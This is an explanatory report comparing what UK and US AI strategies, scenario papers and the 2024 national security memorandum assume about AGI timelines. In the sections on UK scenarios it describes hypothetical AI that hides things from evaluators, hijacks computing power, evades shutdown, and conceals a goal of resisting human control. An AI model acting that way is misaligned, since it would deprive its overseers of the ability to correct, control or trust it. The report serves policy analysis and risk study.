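# What government AI strategies and security assessments assume about transformative AI, 2023 to 2026

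## What counts as an assumption about transformative AI?

Governments set out their plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in national strategies, security directives, defence reviews and similar documents. Most observers regard Canada's 2017 strategy as the first national AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 countries that had one by the end of 2025. Most of these documents deal with research funding, skills, regulation and public services. Some also touch on whether AI will come to do most of the intellectual work that people do now, and how soon. A ten-year plan for a labour market, an army or an electricity grid depends on the answer, even if its drafters didn't write one down. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the European Union have all published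 plans of this kind since 2023, and in most of them the reader has to infer the expected pace of AI.

### Four terms for advanced AI

Transformative AI means AI of any design that changes the economy, society or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, it would include a collection of narrow programs that together reorganised most industries, but not a highly capable system that nobody used.

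Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people's ability across most cognitive work, such as writing, programming, analysis and planning. No government definition is generally accepted, and others use the term loosely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies it to a system as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than most cognitive work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for keeping the term out of policy. AI tends to excel at some tasks while failing at others, so there is no clear point at which it becomes AGI, and a system could threaten national security even if it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. The paper recommends that governments instead watch for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A government that took this advice would not mention AGI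 but might still expect very powerful systems soon.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people across most cognitive work. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The same paper describes how AGI might lead to superintelligence if people build a machine of roughly human ability, that machine builds a better one, and the process continues, possibly at an accelerating rate. If this happened quickly, superintelligence would arrive at nearly the same time as AGI. Since 29 September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI of every kind, so in American documents from that date the phrase does not indicate a level of capability.

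Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though official definitions differ. The term refers to different models as the field advances, so using it implies nothing about what frontier models will be able to do in five years.

### Why a security planner needs a date

Suppose a defence ministry must choose between a new class of warship and a large programme of computing and cyber defence. The ship takes many years to design and build, then serves for decades. If officials expect AGI within five years, they have reason to doubt that they know what the ship will face. They also have reason to spend early on guarding model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. If they expect AGI around 2060, the ship looks like an ordinary purchase.

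The expected date also determines what other officials work on first. A regulator who expects slow progress starts with hiring software and medical devices, while one who expects AGI soon starts with the few companies that train the largest models. Diplomats need years to negotiate a treaty and agree on how to verify it, so a foreign ministry that wants limits on AGI has to open talks long before anyone builds it.

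An essay in The Wire China on the supposed American race with China describes a common assumption that AGI would give crucial strategic advantages to whichever country or actor reached it first. The essay calls the race narrative misleading and notes that people still dispute whether AGI is imminent, so an expectation that makes one government hurry can look like salesmanship to another. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a paper that considers AGI or superintelligence within five years, warns that a country that adopts AI too slowly may decline economically and militarily, while one that adopts it too eagerly may find that people have gradually lost their place in its decisions. Which danger deserves more weight this year depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives.

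Preparing for AGI too late is worse than preparing too early. A government that prepares for AGI by 2030 and does not get it loses money and perhaps some credibility, but some of what it bought, such as better computer security, is still useful. One that prepares for 2050 has no time to prepare if AGI arrives in 2030. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it is not evidence that they are right.

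### How far a document binds its government

Presidential directives come closest to an order. An American executive order or national security memorandum instructs federal agencies to take specific actions, often within a set number of days. It remains in force until a president changes it, though Congress still controls the funding.

National strategies commit a government politically. Ministers announce goals and actions, but the treasury may not fund them, and a later government can drop the plan without repealing anything. Defence reviews resemble strategies but deal with forces and equipment, so their recommendations can lead to contracts that outlast several governments. Some governments ask outside reviewers to write these reviews, then decide which recommendations to accept.

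Intelligence assessments estimate what is likely, so they are a natural place to look for a date for transformative AI, though policymakers may ignore them. Foresight papers describe scenarios, possible futures that officials use to test policies, usually without assigning probabilities. Many carry a notice that they are not government policy, including the UK scenario papers of 2023, which looked ahead to 2030. An alarming scenario in such a paper shows only that officials thought that future worth examining.

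Reports by legislators record the view of a committee or a group of members. They do not bind the executive, though it may come to agree with them. For example, the UK Government recalled in its *National AI Strategy* (2021) that it had agreed with the House of Lords in 2018 that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage.

The kind of document matters because one government can give quite different impressions in two formal policy papers written for different purposes. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* sorts national strategies into types and puts the United States in a growth-oriented group based on its 2025 Action Plan. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a thinner and more targeted text, would have put it in a different group.

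### Four questions for every document

The same four questions, put to each document in turn, make papers of such different kinds comparable:

1. Does it name a level of AI beyond present systems?
2. Does it give a date or a probability for that level?
3. Does it order anything that makes sense only if that level is near?
4. Does it provide for its own revision?

A named capability level can be AGI, superintelligence or a plain description, such as AI that runs a research laboratory unaided. A promise to keep pace with AI is capability-agnostic, meaning that it applies whatever AI turns out to be able to do, so it doesn't commit its drafters to a forecast.

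In this field, a timeline is an expectation of when a given level of AI will arrive. A document contains a timeline commitment if it gives a date, a range of dates or a probability for that arrival. A planning horizon, the furthest date for which a document sets goals, budgets or scenarios, is not in itself a timeline commitment. For example, a strategy can run to 2035 without including any prediction about AI in that year.

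Orders and budgets can imply an unstated expectation. If a president gave an agency 120 days to prepare for AI that can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, the deadline would imply that such AI was close. This is weaker evidence than an explicit statement, since a short deadline may also reflect an election or a budget cycle. The inference holds only where the order would be pointless on a slower timeline. An order to improve computer security, for example, implies nothing about timelines, because better security is worth having on any of them. A document that neither states nor implies an expectation should not be recorded as a forecast of slow progress.

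A review clause requires officials to revisit a document, threshold or definition at set intervals or when AI changes. It shows that the drafters expected their work to become outdated, but not what they thought would cause this.

Passing mentions should be discounted, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has a useful rule for doing so. It counts a provision only if the provision acts on a risk specific to general-purpose AI, such as loss of control, meaning systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down. It excludes provisions that cite such AI only as background to a general measure. The rule would probably exclude many mentions in US federal documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which covers documents from January 2020 to January 2026, finds that most documents that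 mention a given risk devote no more than a few sentences to it.

### A worked example: the UK strategy of 2021

Ministers presented the UK's *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan, to Parliament in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. On page 60, the government states that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes that such AI would bring to the UK and the world. A non-aligned system has goals that differ from those people intended for it.

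So the strategy does refer, more than once, to a level of AI beyond present systems. On page 17 the government takes a "firm stance" that it is critical to take seriously the possibility of AGI and of "more general AI". However, treating AGI as possible is weaker than expecting it, and neither this passage nor the earlier one defines AGI.

The strategy gives no date for AGI. On page 17, the government explains that specific predictions have a long and poor history in AI, and that since the 1950s the promises have remained "about 20 years away". The government does write that other challenges from AI could emerge much sooner than full AGI, and that AI could reshape the world long before any system "wakes up". It is much bolder in comparing AI with James Watt's steam engine and expecting a transformational impact on the whole economy. In the terms above, ministers commit themselves to something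 close to transformative AI while leaving AGI open, which is why the two terms need to be kept separate.

The strategy also explicitly lists its assumptions about the coming decade, which is rare and makes it a good test case. It lists three, none of them about AGI: progress depends on access to people, data, computing power and finance; AI will become mainstream in much of the economy; and regulation will have to keep pace.

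None of the actions ministers ordered depends on AGI being near. They wanted horizon-scanning functions to raise the government's awareness of AI safety within six months. They scheduled work with national security bodies and researchers on catastrophic risks for "next 12 months and beyond", the latest period in the timetable, alongside a review of semiconductor supply chains. A prudent government would do all this whether AGI were ten years off or fifty. If anything, the spending suggests that AGI is distant, because the 1,000 new doctoral places over five years and 2,500 conversion course places that the government cited are most worthwhile if human specialists remain scarce for a good while. But this is a faint implication at most, since ministers may never have thought about the connection.

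The UK strategy provides only partly for revision. The Government promised to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals and to correct course if it was falling short, but these indicators track delivery of the strategy. It also promised more precise and timely monitoring of progress in AI itself, without setting out what would follow if the monitoring found something surprising.

Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Innovation and opportunity* that the strategy can be read primarily as a "signalling" document, and the strategy's foreword does announce an intention to signal to the world. On that reading, ministers used the sentence on page 60 to show researchers and allies that they had heard the concern. The sentence is good evidence that the British government did not dismiss AGI in 2021, but very weak evidence about when the government expected it.

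### What studies of many strategies have found

Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct search for AGI in official texts. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, they examined documents from eleven countries (Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the UK and the US), the EU and other international bodies, and concluded that none of them addresses AGI.

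This finding is sound as a description of the documents reviewed, but it does not establish that the eleven governments have ignored AGI. For the UK, the study covers the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a House of Lords bill, but not the 2021 strategy, which would have been a counterexample. For the US, it covers two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget on how federal agencies use and buy AI, which are unlikely to contain a forecast of AGI. The study's table of word frequencies does not help either, since it covers ten words such as "risk", "privacy" and "ethic" but leaves out AGI.

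Faveri and Bhasin studied a larger set of documents, 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They read the texts, drew up categories from the patterns they saw, and then reread everything to mark where each category occurred. Of the 74 national strategies, 71 included support for research, 68 included ethical use of AI, and 59 included the ambition to become a leader in AI. Only 15 included national security as a goal. The results they discuss do not include AGI, and they suggest adding AI safety frameworks to future rounds of coding. Because the categories came from patterns in the texts, a subject that few governments raise was unlikely to get its own category. The absence of a subject from the results therefore suggests that it is rare, but doesn't show how rare.

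Faveri and Bhasin included only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country, which ruled out the AI strategy of Canada's defence department, among others. They note that national security may score low because governments write separate strategies for it. Planners' expectations about powerful AI would most likely appear in those separate strategies.

In a smaller study, *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read in full 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. Their result therefore does not depend on whether a particular term appears. Every government presented AI as a means of development. Where governments discussed safety, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and jobs, and gave little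 attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. Morocco went furthest in discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

### What public texts cannot show

Software allows much bigger samples. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, used it to analyse 213 documents on the AI plans of 54 countries. But a program that searches for one phrase misses its synonyms. In the UK strategy, a search for "AGI" would miss "more general AI" and the reference on page 60 to "unsafe future versions of the technology". Translation can cause the opposite error, a false match. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the Chinese phrase has been in official AI plans since 2017 and may be better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". If so, anyone counting mentions of AGI in English versions of Chinese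 plans would attribute to Beijing an ambition it had not declared.

A public directive or review may also have a classified annex, and officials have good reason to put estimates of a rival's progress there. A government that publishes no timeline may therefore still have a detailed private forecast, and outsiders cannot tell how often this is the case.

A document's silence about AGI is weak evidence of what its drafters assume, because it has many possible causes. They may disbelieve in AGI, or think it plausible but distrust dates, as the British did in 2021. They may also have no interest in it or be writing about something else. Koundouri and colleagues suggest two more explanations, that lawmakers consider existing law adequate or that they mean to legislate only once somebody has built AGI. Iluobe and Selvan discuss another, that governments short of money for health, schools and power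 treat AI safety as a luxury, but they find it incomplete because several of the harms have already arrived. The text alone seldom shows which explanation is right. Speeches, testimony and budgets sometimes do, particularly when the officials responsible for them are also responsible for the document.

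## What did UK government scenarios say AI could do by 2030?

Two years after the *National AI Strategy*, British officials wrote about AGI again, at more length, for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government published three papers the week before the summit. The main one, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), discusses what the best models could do and what might go wrong. Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), looks ahead to 2030 and came from the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* (2023), is a short security assessment that looks about 18 months ahead.

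Annex A contained short versions of five scenarios for 2030, with a fuller report due "shortly". That report, Annex C, is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It is dated January 2024, but the government released it in April 2025, a year and a half after Annex A. A new set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), followed on 15 June 2026.

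### Who stood behind the summit papers

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for Annex A between April and September 2023, and more than 70 people from industry, academia and policy making for Annexes A and C together. It also paid for a small public engagement exercise, in which participants put safety ahead of capability. Eight outside reviewers commented on the main paper, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. According to a notice at the front, the paper represents neither the reviewers' views nor government policy.

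Annex A opens with a similar notice, and the collection's web page, *Frontier AI* (UK government, 2023), repeats the point. Because of these notices, nobody can quote the papers as Britain's official forecast or hold a department to them. Ministers still made use of them. In the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (UK government, 2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, claimed that Britain was the first country to summarise the risks formally. The papers contain little about what the Treasury or the Ministry of Defence assumed in their own plans.

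### What officials wrote about AGI in 2023

In the main paper, the UK government expected rapid progress to continue for several years. It reasoned that progress came from better algorithms, more spending on computing power, better chips and improvements made to models after training, so trouble with one was unlikely to stop the rest. Officials were less sure about progress after 2030, because keeping up the pace would probably require spending hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run and finding more good data than is readily available on the internet. They also noted that AI might speed up AI research, which would leave less time to prepare.

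Officials then cited odds for human-level AI, all taken from other sources. In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance by 2035 above 10%, and some extrapolations from computing costs and research effort gave similar odds. The paper adds that these surveys had attracted criticism, and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match general human abilities within twenty years.

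In Annex A, the UK government instead reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. The two figures are compatible, since a researcher could give 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2060. But a minister who saw only the Annex A figure might feel less urgency about the next decade than one who saw only the first.

The experts whom the Office consulted disagreed even more widely. Their estimates for when the first AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some did not think AGI was possible. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033. Officials warned that many of those who called AGI imminent had a commercial interest in saying so, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investment and users. They also acknowledged that people inside the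 laboratories may know more about what the next generation of models will do. Independent experts generally could not see inside the models, so they had trouble checking the laboratories' claims.

The dates experts gave for AGI reflected a disagreement about method. Some thought that applying more computing power and data to existing designs would keep producing new abilities. Others thought this would stop working and that AGI would need significant advances in design. Officials said the existing approach could falter because of a shortage of computing power, a plateau in the gains from scale, a lack of good data, or disappointing adoption. Anyone forecasting AGI in 2023 had to judge each of these possibilities.

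The UK government suggested, much as *Superintelligence Strategy* later did, that focusing on AGI might be unproductive, because a model's danger comes from its particular abilities and how people use them. This is a good argument about risk, but it helps less with labour markets or defence, where much depends on whether and when AI can do most of the work.

On existential risk, officials concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat from highly capable AI that was misaligned or that people failed to control. Such a model would need some control over systems that matter, such as weapons or finance, and the ability to defeat whatever people did to stop it. Officials described three routes:

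- A self-improving system pursues its goals in harmful ways and resists correction.
- One company gets so far ahead that its model runs, or underlies, many key systems, which then fail together.
- People gradually hand over critical systems until they can no longer manage without AI that they don't understand.

Many of the experts thought the risk very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. The conclusion that it could not be ruled out is modest, since almost nothing short of proof that the danger is impossible would contradict it. But it left the question open in a paper that the government took to an international summit.

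### How the Office built the five scenarios

The Government Office for Science began with five factors that mattered a great deal for AI and that nobody could predict with confidence. It called them critical uncertainties:

- capability, meaning what AI systems can do
- ownership, access and constraints, meaning who controls the models, who can use them and what holds them back
- safety
- the level and distribution of use
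- the geopolitical context

The Government Office for Science later explained that its officials drew an axis for each of the five factors, with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 at its ends. This gave 32 possible combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the Office wrote a narrative for each.

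Experts voted for the scenarios to get variety, not because they thought them likely, so the number that include AGI doesn't indicate how probable it is. The Office also left out any new action by the British government, because officials planned to test such actions against the scenarios, and it deliberately included no benign future. As a result, all five scenarios are gloomier than a forecast would need to be.

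Only one of the five scenarios clearly reaches AGI. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a large company claims as 2030 approaches that it has built AGI. Sceptics object, but the evidence seems to favour the company. Its system can do almost any cognitive task without specific training, and tests suggest it may be able to improve itself. The system knows that evaluators are testing it, so they cannot tell whether it is hiding things. Some researchers fear it could lead to superintelligence.

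"Unpredictable Advanced AI" gets the same top score for capability, 5 out of 5. In it, open-source developers combine several AI systems into agents that plan, learn to use new software and sometimes hijack data and computing power to finish a job. Nobody in the scenario calls them AGI, and the text is vague about how much human work they could do. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scores 4, but its systems are relatively narrow and automate many jobs in certain industries. "AI 'Wild West'" scores 3 and is mainly about fraud, impersonation and other misuse of moderately capable tools. In "AI Disappoints", which scores 1, systems still struggle with multi-step tasks and investors have moved on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

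### The scenarios of June 2026

The Government Office for Science worked on the new set of scenarios with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Thirteen departments and public bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops. Outside experts who advised or reviewed drafts included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. More of government was involved than in the hurried work of 2023, though the report again carries a notice that it is not policy.

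The method stayed the same, with one more uncertainty. Labour displacement now has its own axis, because firms can use AI heavily without dismissing many people. The Office also sorted the scenarios into three capability trajectories, according to whether progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off compared with current trends. An annex describes each trajectory separately, so that a department can use it without the rest of the story:

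- **Slowed.** AI beats experts at work that a computer can check, such as programming and cybersecurity, and writes nearly all code. It is weak at open-ended tasks and original ideas, and people still have to step in from time to time.
- **Continued.** AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. It completes projects that might take an experienced person a month or longer, usually under high-level direction.
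- **Taken off.** AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It has automated AI research, so each generation of systems helps to build a better one.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the slowed trajectory and include a market correction in 2028. They differ mainly in who has the technology. In Slow Burn, firms give AI little autonomy and defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, attackers gain the advantage, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

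Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both assume the continued trajectory, and their AI has essentially the same abilities. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, real wages grow as they did in the 2000s, and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. In Transformation Economy, firms replace people with AI, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits go abroad. British growth falls. Knowing how capable AI will be in 2030 is therefore not enough to predict whether the economy will boom or slump.

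In the Take-Off scenario, AI surpasses experts from 2029. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which keeps the best systems to itself for months before giving allies limited access. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows rapidly. The leading AI already runs critical systems and has acquired a goal of resisting human control, which it conceals.

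None of the five narratives uses the term AGI, but the report's glossary defines it as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. Three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, meet that definition by 2030. The report also quotes a stricter definition, a system that can do any cognitive task a human can, which only Take-Off comes close to meeting. Take-Off also comes close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, although its AI far outperforms experts only in certain fields.

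### What changed between the two sets

The Government Office for Science matched each new scenario except Augmented Growth with the old one it most resembles. Augmented Growth is new and replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes moved into Take-Off.

| 2023 scenario | Capability score and best AI in 2030 | 2026 scenario | Capability score and best AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1: struggles with tasks of several steps | Slow Burn | 1: writes nearly all code, weak at open-ended work |
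| AI "Wild West" | 3: moderately capable, convincing fakes | Open Frontier | 1: much as in Slow Burn |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5: autonomous agents from open-source developers | Augmented Growth | 3: matches an average person at most cognitive tasks |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4: narrow systems that automate many jobs | Transformation Economy | 3: matches an average person at most cognitive tasks |
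| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5: a system that its maker calls AGI | Take-Off | 5: outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The 2026 scenarios describe more capable AI than the 2023 scenarios at every level, although three of the scores fell. The lower scores don't show that officials became more cautious, because the scale changed. A score of 1 in 2026 still means AI substantially more capable than that year's systems, so scores can be compared only within a set. In the slowest 2026 scenario, AI beats experts at programming and plans and delegates work among teams of agents. In the 2023 set, agents that could plan their own work appeared in one of the two most capable scenarios, as a surprise of the late 2020s.

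In the 2023 scenarios, human-level AI appeared only as one company's disputed claim, in one scenario, at the very end of the period. In the 2026 scenarios, it arrives if progress continues. Loss of control also became more concrete. The 2023 paper raised it only as a worry about what a very advanced system might be hiding, but in Open Frontier, a 2026 scenario in which progress has slowed, rogue systems have already gathered resources and evaded shutdown. The official wording also became stronger, going from "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat to a finding that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervene.

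The annex that lists these changes isn't fully reliable. It gives Slow Burn a score of 2 for access to models, while the narrative gives it 3. It also leaves out some changes, such as the fall in capability from 4 to 3 between AI Disrupts the Workforce and Transformation Economy.

A second inconsistency matters more because it concerns the trend relative to which officials defined the three trajectories. To show how fast AI had progressed, the Government Office for Science cited METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. According to the report, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But an annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have produced an increase to only about 40 minutes by February 2026.

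Despite its name, the "continued" trajectory assumes slower progress than even the slower METR trend. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every seven months, AI would manage tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, in the spring of 2028, while the scenario allows until 2029 or 2030. Some of that gap is reasonable, because METR's measure covers tidy software tasks at 50% reliability and the scenario describes dependable work across most office jobs. The Office also warned against simple extrapolation from any single benchmark.

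### Planning without probabilities

Neither set gives any scenario a probability. In 2026 the Government Office for Science said that estimating likelihood was outside the report's scope. But its officials did expect AI to approach human level in some strategically important fields within the next few years, before it does so in others. The disagreement about AGI had barely changed since 2023. Officials wrote that AGI could arrive before 2030 if existing techniques scale fast enough, or significantly later if it needs a different design.

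The Office justified leaving out probabilities by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. An insurer can use past cases to calculate the probability of a risk such as a house fire. Nobody can do that for AGI, and more data won't settle the matter when people don't know the full range of outcomes. Planners can still ask whether a policy would hold up in several quite different futures, which only have to be plausible. The UK government had already argued in Annex A that numerical forecasts depend on assumptions about the future, often draw on a narrow group of experts, and regularly overestimate or underestimate technological progress. Any official figure would also have had to average expert predictions that ranged from 2025 to never.

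Departments get three fairly practical methods for using the scenarios. In backcasting, a team picks the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that lead there. In stress testing, it runs a proposed policy through all five scenarios to see where the policy fails. In the third method, it considers what a sudden shock would do, for instance if agreed safety checks turned out not to work. The 2023 exercise produced a few actions that looked sensible in every scenario, including reducing bias in models, teaching people to use AI safely and cooperating more with other countries.

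The report doesn't say how likely each of its five scenarios is, which makes it hard to judge policies that pay off in only some of them. Suppose a measure costs £100 million and would save £1 billion, but only in Take-Off. It is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 10%. An official who puts the chance at 2% will reject the measure, one who puts it at 30% will approve it, and both can cite the report without misreading it. They can each keep their original view and never discuss the disagreement that should have been the subject of the meeting. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026), an article for civil servants, also describes all five without indicating which is more likely.

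When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It reasoned that the question for health was how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That may well be right, and it is a stronger claim about timelines than any in the main report. But without the two dropped scenarios, the exercise can't show what would happen to a health service that planned around AI that never became good enough. The Government Office for Science published the exercise as a model for others, although its own guidance on stress testing is to use all five scenarios.

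Officials would have found it awkward to assign probabilities to the five narratives. The Office points out that they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future could move from one to another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. The three trajectories mostly avoid this problem, because by the end of 2030 AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off. A panel could reasonably have given a probability range for each.

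The government already had a way to give its scenarios probabilities. In Annex B, analysts tied their wording to a probability scale on which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" means 40–50% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. They applied it to contested questions about AI, judging it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Forecasting seven years ahead is much harder than forecasting 18 months ahead, and the ranges for 2030 might have been very wide. A department could still have used them to judge whether it could safely ignore the Take-Off scenario. However, the press would probably have reported any published figure as "the government's forecast" without its caveats, which is presumably one reason to leave figures out of a paper that isn't policy.

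Good indicators could partly serve the same purpose, because two officials who start with estimates of 2% and 30% should move closer together as evidence comes in. The Government Office for Science asks departments how they would know which future they were heading towards and what they would need to measure, but it leaves each department to find its own answers. It sets no date for a third edition.

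## What did the 2024 US National Security Memorandum expect of AI?

On 24 October 2024, a year after the Bletchley Park summit, President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, or NSM-25. It has far more force than the British scenarios because it gives orders to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and several other departments, many with deadlines set in days. The memorandum doesn't mention AGI or give a date for any level of AI. But it does describe where it expected AI to head, and its orders give some idea of how soon it expected trouble.

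### Where the memorandum came from

NSM-25 originated in Executive Order 14110, Biden's wide-ranging AI order of 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to send the president a proposed memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work. The memorandum had to guide agencies in adopting AI, with safeguards where it might affect people's rights or safety, and direct continued action against adversaries' use of AI. NSM-25 includes a forecast that section 4.8 did not require.

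Officials named early strategy papers on nuclear and space technology as a direct inspiration for the memorandum, NSM-25, according to Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Allen and Goldston give the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. They call the analogy imperfect because NSM-25 does not advocate an arms build-up, but they think it shows how important the administration considered AI.

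### A trend without a date

The memorandum's forecast takes up four sentences in section 1(e). Biden writes that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating". He names four: algorithmic improvements that build on one another, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest in research and development, and larger sets of training data. He concludes that "AI under the current paradigm may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." He adds that such systems need different resources and skills from earlier technologies.

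The statement about drivers describes the current inputs to AI. Only the conclusion is about the resulting capabilities, and it uses the verb "may". That wording is compatible with expecting AGI by 2027, and also with putting the chance of further progress at one in five. It also doesn't specify how powerful AI might become, since "more powerful" could mean slightly better chatbots or machines that outperform every scientist. British officials reasoned from much the same drivers in 2023 but went further, writing that they expected rapid progress to continue for several years.

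The National Security Memorandum used stronger language about espionage and the reach of AI than about growth in AI's capabilities. It said that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances for their own purposes, and that AI is "likely" to affect almost every area of national security. It also warned that competitors "may soon" spend more on research than American developers could match without government support.

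Even so, section 1(e) lists four reasons for AI progress to continue and none why it might stop, which suggests the government thought continued progress likely. The section commits the government to the view that AI will become more capable, but not to how fast or how far. Many strategies go less far, promising only to keep pace with AI, whatever its capabilities.

On the same day, the administration described the memorandum to the public in bolder terms. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), the memorandum starts from the premise that progress in frontier AI will have major implications for American security and diplomacy "in the near future". The fact sheet says "will" instead of "may" and gives a time, though a vague one. But its prediction is easier to meet because it concerns implications rather than a level of capability. The models of 2024 could have had significant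 implications for hacking or intelligence analysis without improving at all. The fact sheet is therefore good evidence that officials felt some urgency, but poor evidence that they expected AGI soon.

On a White House press call the evening before, an anonymous official used similar language, calling frontier AI "poised to shape" geopolitical, military and intelligence competition (*Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the best explanation of the cautious wording. He told an audience of officers that the experts he had met disagreed about whether AI would keep growing exponentially or level off, and that policy had to be ready for the whole range of possibilities (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

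### What the orders imply

The memorandum's orders, which agencies had to act on, are more specific than section 1(e). The table lists the orders most relevant to the expected pace of AI, with their deadlines as calendar dates.

| Order | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities to cover foreign threats to American AI | National Security Council staff, Director of National Intelligence's office | 90 days (22 January 2025) |
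| Develop classified tests of models' ability to aid cyberattacks | National Security Agency | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | Energy, Homeland Security, AI Safety Institute | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
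| Report to the president on tests of models, then at least yearly | AI Safety Institute, Energy | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| Write guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer | White House science, security and pandemic offices | 540 days (17 April 2026) |
| Consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities | Pentagon, Energy, intelligence agencies | None |

NSM-25's expectations of AI are clearest in the tests it called for. Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The institute was to check whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on their own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last item is the closest NSM-25 comes to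 the idea of AI that improves AI. The list largely overlaps with the three warning signs that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed the following year.

The hurry to run such tests suggests that officials thought some of these dangerous abilities might appear within the next model generation or two, and the memorandum refers to risks from "current and near-future AI systems". The Department of Energy had to finish its first nuclear evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it, which suits a field in which companies release new models every few months. But the tests were also a way to find out whether models had these abilities, so a government that gave them only a 5% chance of appearing soon could reasonably have ordered the same programme. Expecting such abilities also does not imply expecting AGI, because a model could help make a pathogen while falling far short of it.

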